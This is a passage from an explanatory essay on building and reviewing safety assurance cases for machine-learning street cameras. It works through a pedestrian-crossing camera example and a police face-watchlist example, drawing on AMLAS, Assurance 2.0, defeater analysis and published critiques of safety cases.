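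AMLAS has gaps that matter for a street camera. It requires evidence that the test computer resembles the one in service, but doesn't explain how to provide it. It also covers security only where security affects safety. In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), Borg, Henriksson and colleagues applied AMLAS to a camera that brakes a simulated car for pedestrians. Their safety case was large, with 34 documents and other items, even though they had kept the operating domain very small. They left out deliberate attacks, as the car-safety standard they followed does, so a supplier of street cameras would have to add an argument about such attacks.

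### Assurance 2.0

Bloomfield and Rushby's framework, Assurance 2.0, deals more with whether the argument is sound than with which documents to produce. A developer could use AMLAS to gather the evidence and Assurance 2.0 to challenge it.

Bloomfield and Rushby want each step to be deductive, meaning that a claim must be true if its sub-claims are true. "The camera copes with these five hazards" doesn't imply "the crossing is safe" without a further claim that there are no other serious hazards. If nobody can support that claim yet, it stays in the case as a visible gap.

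They also ask whether the evidence would look different if the claim were false. One measure they recommend is

W = (P(e | c) − P(e | not c)) / (P(e | c) + P(e | not c))

where P(e | c) is the chance of getting the evidence if the claim is true, and P(e | not c) is the chance of getting it if the claim is false. Take the claim that a camera misses only 1 person in 2,000 in snow at night. A summer test has a weight of zero, because a camera that is useless in snow would pass it just as easily. A test of 100 staged crossings in snow, with no misses, has a weight of 0.99 against the alternative that the camera misses 1 person in 20. Against the alternative that it misses 1 in 100, the weight is only 0.44, since such a camera would pass more than a third of the time. Bloomfield and Rushby generally prefer judgements such as "low" or "high" to numbers, but either way the reviewer has to say which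 alternative the test rules out.

The developers must also search for defeaters and deal with each one by showing that it is mistaken, changing the system or the case, or knowingly accepting it as a residual doubt. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) adds that the case has failed if a significant doubt remains that nobody can remove or reduce. It points out that Bloomfield and Rushby give no threshold for how much weight is enough, so the authority still has to set one.

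Records of doubts are often poor. In *Defeater Cards*, Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026) reviewed 46 papers and designed a standard card for recording who raised a doubt, how they found it, which version it affects, what the developers did about it, what risk remains and what should prompt them to look again. The card also keeps the arguments that reviewers rejected, so that the next reviewer can see why. Gohar and colleagues have tried it on only two cases, but an operator could adopt it with little effort.

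### A camera that gives pedestrians more time

The figures in this example are illustrative. A crossing is 12 metres wide, and pedestrians get 15 seconds before the traffic may move. Somebody who walks at 1.2 metres a second needs 10 seconds, but somebody who walks at 0.6 needs 20. The council wants a camera to extend the pedestrians' green while anyone is still on the road, up to a total of 30 seconds. Pedestrians use the crossing 400 times a day, and 20 of these are slow crossings, in which someone is still on the road after 15 seconds.

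The main hazard is that traffic gets a green light during a slow crossing. At present this happens 20 times a day. With a camera that missed 1 slow crossing in 1,000, it would happen about once every 50 days. AMLAS lets developers justify a limit by comparing it with an existing system, and this comparison is a good reason to accept 1 in 1,000. If the council already gave everyone 30 seconds and wanted the camera only to shorten queues, the same limit would introduce a new danger.

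The top claim is that, at this crossing over the next twelve months, the traffic will get a green light during no more than 1 in 1,000 slow crossings. As in the earlier requirement for people waiting to cross, a separate limit of 1 in 200 applies to children, to wheelchair users, at night and in bad weather. Six sub-claims support it:

| Sub-claim | Main evidence | A doubt to resolve |
|---|---|---|
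| The hazard list is complete | Study of the junction by signal engineers and disabled pedestrians | Someone who has fallen may not look like a pedestrian |
| The camera misses few slow crossings | 3,000 slow crossings without a miss, on sites and days the developers never saw; 600 for each separate limit | The video may lack some conditions |
| The controller gets the message in time | Timing of the whole chain on the real device, in heat and with a crowd in view | A frozen program may keep reporting an empty road |
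| Attackers cannot easily make the crossing dangerous | Tests with a covered lens, forged messages and unsigned software | Someone may steal the camera's keys |
| Faults lead to a longer green | Trials in which testers unplug, cover and freeze the camera | The monitor may overlook a fault |
| Performance lasts | Monthly checks with a second camera | The second camera may have the same blind spot |

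The first sub-claim matters because some people would not have enough time to cross even if the camera worked perfectly. Anyone who walks slower than 0.4 metres a second needs more than 30 seconds, so the council needs evidence about how slowly people walk at the crossing.

The controller ends the pedestrians' green early only if the road has looked empty for two seconds, so losing someone for a few frames does no harm. The 610-millisecond slow case in the earlier timing budget would also be harmless. Each message includes the time its image was taken, and if the newest image is more than a second old, the controller gives pedestrians the full 30 seconds.

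The threat model covers a passer-by who knows nothing about the vision model, a vandal who can reach the lens, and an intruder who takes over the camera through the network. The passer-by gains nothing from being invisible in front of traffic, so the supplier can argue in writing that it doesn't need to test clothing optimised to evade detection. It should still test ordinary clothes with bold patterns. If the vandal covers the lens, the controller switches to a 30-second green. The intruder is the most dangerous, because they could report an empty road every time. The council can limit the damage by letting the camera lengthen the green but never shorten it below 15 seconds, and engineers can prove that the controller follows this rule. The worst the intruder could then do is restore the old timing, which would still endanger people who now rely on the extra time and set out when they previously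 wouldn't have.

To monitor the system, the second camera takes one picture whenever the traffic gets its green light. That produces about 12,000 pictures a month, which one person can check in under seven hours at two seconds each. A camera at the limit would average 0.6 misses a month and have three or more in only about 2% of months. The case can therefore require an investigation after any miss and withdrawal after three in a month. Withdrawal means every pedestrian gets 30 seconds until the supplier finds the cause. The council should also withdraw the camera at once if it releases the traffic and someone is injured as a result, or if nobody can establish which software it is running.

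### No snow at night

At 20 slow crossings a day, recording 3,000 takes five months at one site or 15 days at ten similar sites. A supplier in a hurry would choose the ten sites, but 15 days of video recorded in June would contain no snow.

The lack of snow in the video may weaken several claims, although in a diagram it looks like a gap under only the sub-claim about missed detections. The supplier probably used the same video to set the monitor's alarm limits, so the monitor may not recognise a snow-covered view as a problem. Snowflakes lit by headlights may produce so many false detections that the computer slows down and the timing changes. After a mild winter, the service record won't include snow either. Bloomfield and Rushby note that an argument is no longer a tree once one claim supports several branches, and a reviewer should trace each assumption to every place that depends on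 it.

The effect can be large. Suppose the detector misses 1 slow crossing in 1,000 and the monitor overlooks 1 in 10 of the conditions that cause misses. Multiplying these rates gives 1 dangerous release in 10,000 slow crossings. Now suppose that 1% of slow crossings happen on snowy nights, when the detector misses 1 in 5 and the monitor overlooks half of the conditions that cause those misses, while the original rates hold the rest of the time. The true rate is then about 11 in 10,000, which is above the limit. Multiplying the two components' true averages for the year would still underestimate it, at about 3 in 10,000, because both components perform worse on the same nights.

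Testing this condition in service is impractical because recording 600 slow crossings would take 20 years, with ten snowy nights a year and three slow crossings on each. The supplier can stage crossings with volunteers in a snowier town, or the council can exclude snow at night from the operating domain and have a weather station signal the controller to give everyone 30 seconds. The weather station is better for this than the image monitor because its setup did not use the June video. Drivers would wait up to 15 seconds longer at each pedestrian green on a few nights a year.

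### Why confidence does not multiply

People often want one figure for their confidence in the whole case. If they are 95% confident in each of six sub-claims and all six must hold, multiplying gives 74%. Bloomfield and Rushby allow multiplying only if the sub-claims are independent and together guarantee the top claim. Without independence, the safe method is to add the six 5% doubts, which gives a confidence of at least 70%, though it could be as high as 95% if the sub-claims would all fail together. If each 95% came from a test that assumed the June video was representative, none of these figures includes the doubt about snow.

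More elaborate calculations have not solved the problem. In *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, a study for NASA, Graydon and Holloway (2016) examined 12 published methods and found examples in which nine gave implausible results. With one method, reducing confidence in the completeness of the hazard list from 99.9% to 0.1% lowered the calculated confidence in safety only from 90% to 86%. With another, merging 19 hazards into one turned an unchanged system with unchanged evidence from an acceptable case into an unacceptable one.

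*How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) describes another proposal, which is to count how many known defeaters the developers have resolved. But a case with 19 of 20 resolved is no better than one with 9 of 10 if the remaining doubt in both is about snow at night, and a supplier can improve its count by listing trivial doubts. An authority learns more from the weakest sub-claim and the list of remaining doubts.

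### The same method for a face watchlist

If the police use a camera to look for faces on a watchlist, much of the evidence about device security and software versions can be reused, but the top claim has to change. It must cover innocent people whom officers stop, wanted people whom the system misses, and whether the deployment is lawful.

Error rates by group become a central branch of the assurance case. Suppose the limit is one false alert per 10,000 passers-by in each group. Testers would need about 30,000 volunteers from every group to show this directly. They could instead test with a watchlist of 180,000 faces, rather than the 1,800 planned for the street. If false alerts rise in proportion to the length of the list, the limit becomes 1 in 100, and about 300 volunteers from each group would be enough. The result then depends on false alerts rising in this way for every group and on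 the two lists having a similar mix of people, so the case must include evidence for both.

The threshold also links two branches of the case, because raising it reduces both false alerts and correct recognitions. The case must use the same threshold throughout, or the supplier could report false alerts at one setting and recognition at another.

Unlike the crossing, the watchlist depends on a human reviewer, so the police need to measure how often officers reject false alerts. They can't simply multiply the officers' error rate by the software's, because both may misidentify a passer-by who closely resembles a wanted person.

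The legal branch differs from the rest because no accuracy figure can make up for a failure in it. South Wales Police lost the *Bridges* case partly because the rules were too loose, and a good test result would not have fixed that.

The supplier also needs much more evidence that the system resists attack. People on the list have a strong reason to avoid recognition, so the supplier can no longer argue that nobody has a motive to attack the system, and the case needs the full range of hostile tests. The fallback is simpler than at the crossing because the system stops raising alerts if it fails.

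### Do assurance cases work?

Critics say that writing a document to show that a system is safe encourages people to look for favourable evidence. Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, reports that researchers have found it extremely difficult, or even impossible, to produce a safety case free of this bias. Bloomfield and Rushby's main remedy is an active search for defeaters. They also suggest a countercase, in which a separate team argues that the system is unsafe. That team needs only one strong defeater to succeed. Countercases are a sensible idea, but in 2020 Bloomfield and Rushby did not yet know how useful they are in practice.

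A safety case can also be written without making the system safer. After a British Nimrod military aircraft was lost over Afghanistan in 2006, the official review found that its safety case was "riddled with errors" and had missed the key dangers, as *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) recounts. MIT Energy Initiative's *risk management in the oil and gas industry* cites Nimrod to warn of a culture in which employees write elaborate arguments that a system is safe and do little to make it so. Supporters can rightly reply that the Nimrod safety case was a bad one, but if they explain every failure this way, no accident could count against the method.

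There is little evidence that safety cases are beneficial, as some of the method's developers acknowledge. In *Safety Cases*, Habli, Alexander and Hawkins report finding little serious research into whether safety cases are worth their cost, and describe the published success stories as "little more than detailed anecdotes". Habli and Hawkins also co-wrote AMLAS. The three point out that most other safety methods lack such evidence too, partly because companies keep their cases confidential and can't afford to build a system twice for comparison. They would rather ask when a safety case works better than the alternatives.

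The main alternative to an assurance case is a detailed standard that sets out exactly what the supplier must do. This works well for speed meters. For cameras with learned models, the European standards are unfinished and leave many limits to the supplier or buyer, so somebody has to justify them anyway. An assurance case might also expose faults in the links between organisations. For the English motorway cameras, it would have needed a claim that the camera and the sign changed speed limits together, though nobody can know whether that claim would have been included.

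An authority can at least test its own review process. It can plant a few serious flaws in a copy of a case, such as a missing condition or results from an old software version, and count how many the reviewers find.

### Independent review and reopening

Reviewers should see the claims and limits before testing starts, when a missing condition is still easy to add. Bloomfield and Rushby observe that outside reviewers usually arrive near the end. Reviewers also need the raw results and the right to run their own tests. Hawkins and colleagues want reviewers to be more independent when the stakes are higher. Engineers from another council might be enough for the crossing, but the watchlist's reviewer should be independent of both the police and the supplier, and should publish the findings.

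After approval, the operator needs rules for reopening the case:

| Change | What to reopen |
|---|---|
| New or retrained model | Labelled tests, hostile tests, timing and the monitor's alarm limits |
| New chip or supporting software | Comparison of stored images, and timing |
| Moved camera, new road layout or new street lamps | Operating domain, test data and camera position |
| New type of attack, or a stolen key | Threat model and attack tests |
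| Three misses in a month, or an injury | The branch that failed and every branch that shares its assumptions |
| New purpose | The whole case, starting with the hazards and the legal basis |

AMLAS requires developers to repeat the deployment stage for every update. The proof about the controller still holds when the model changes because it doesn't depend on the model, but the service record applies only to the old version. The old model should stay in use until the new one passes, unless the update fixes a dangerous fault. In that case, the crossing can give everyone 30 seconds until the new model passes.

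Engineers should compare each new model with both the version it replaces and the version the authority first approved. If each update is allowed to miss up to 10% more people than the last, ten updates can raise misses to 2.6 times the original number, even though each one passes the comparison with the version before it. Engineers also need fresh test images from time to time.

Frequent retraining also leaves too little time to test each version in live use. The site has about 600 slow crossings a month, so a model replaced every month would never reach 3,000 there. The council would have to accept fewer updates, pool results from sites that run the same version, or rely mainly on replayed video.
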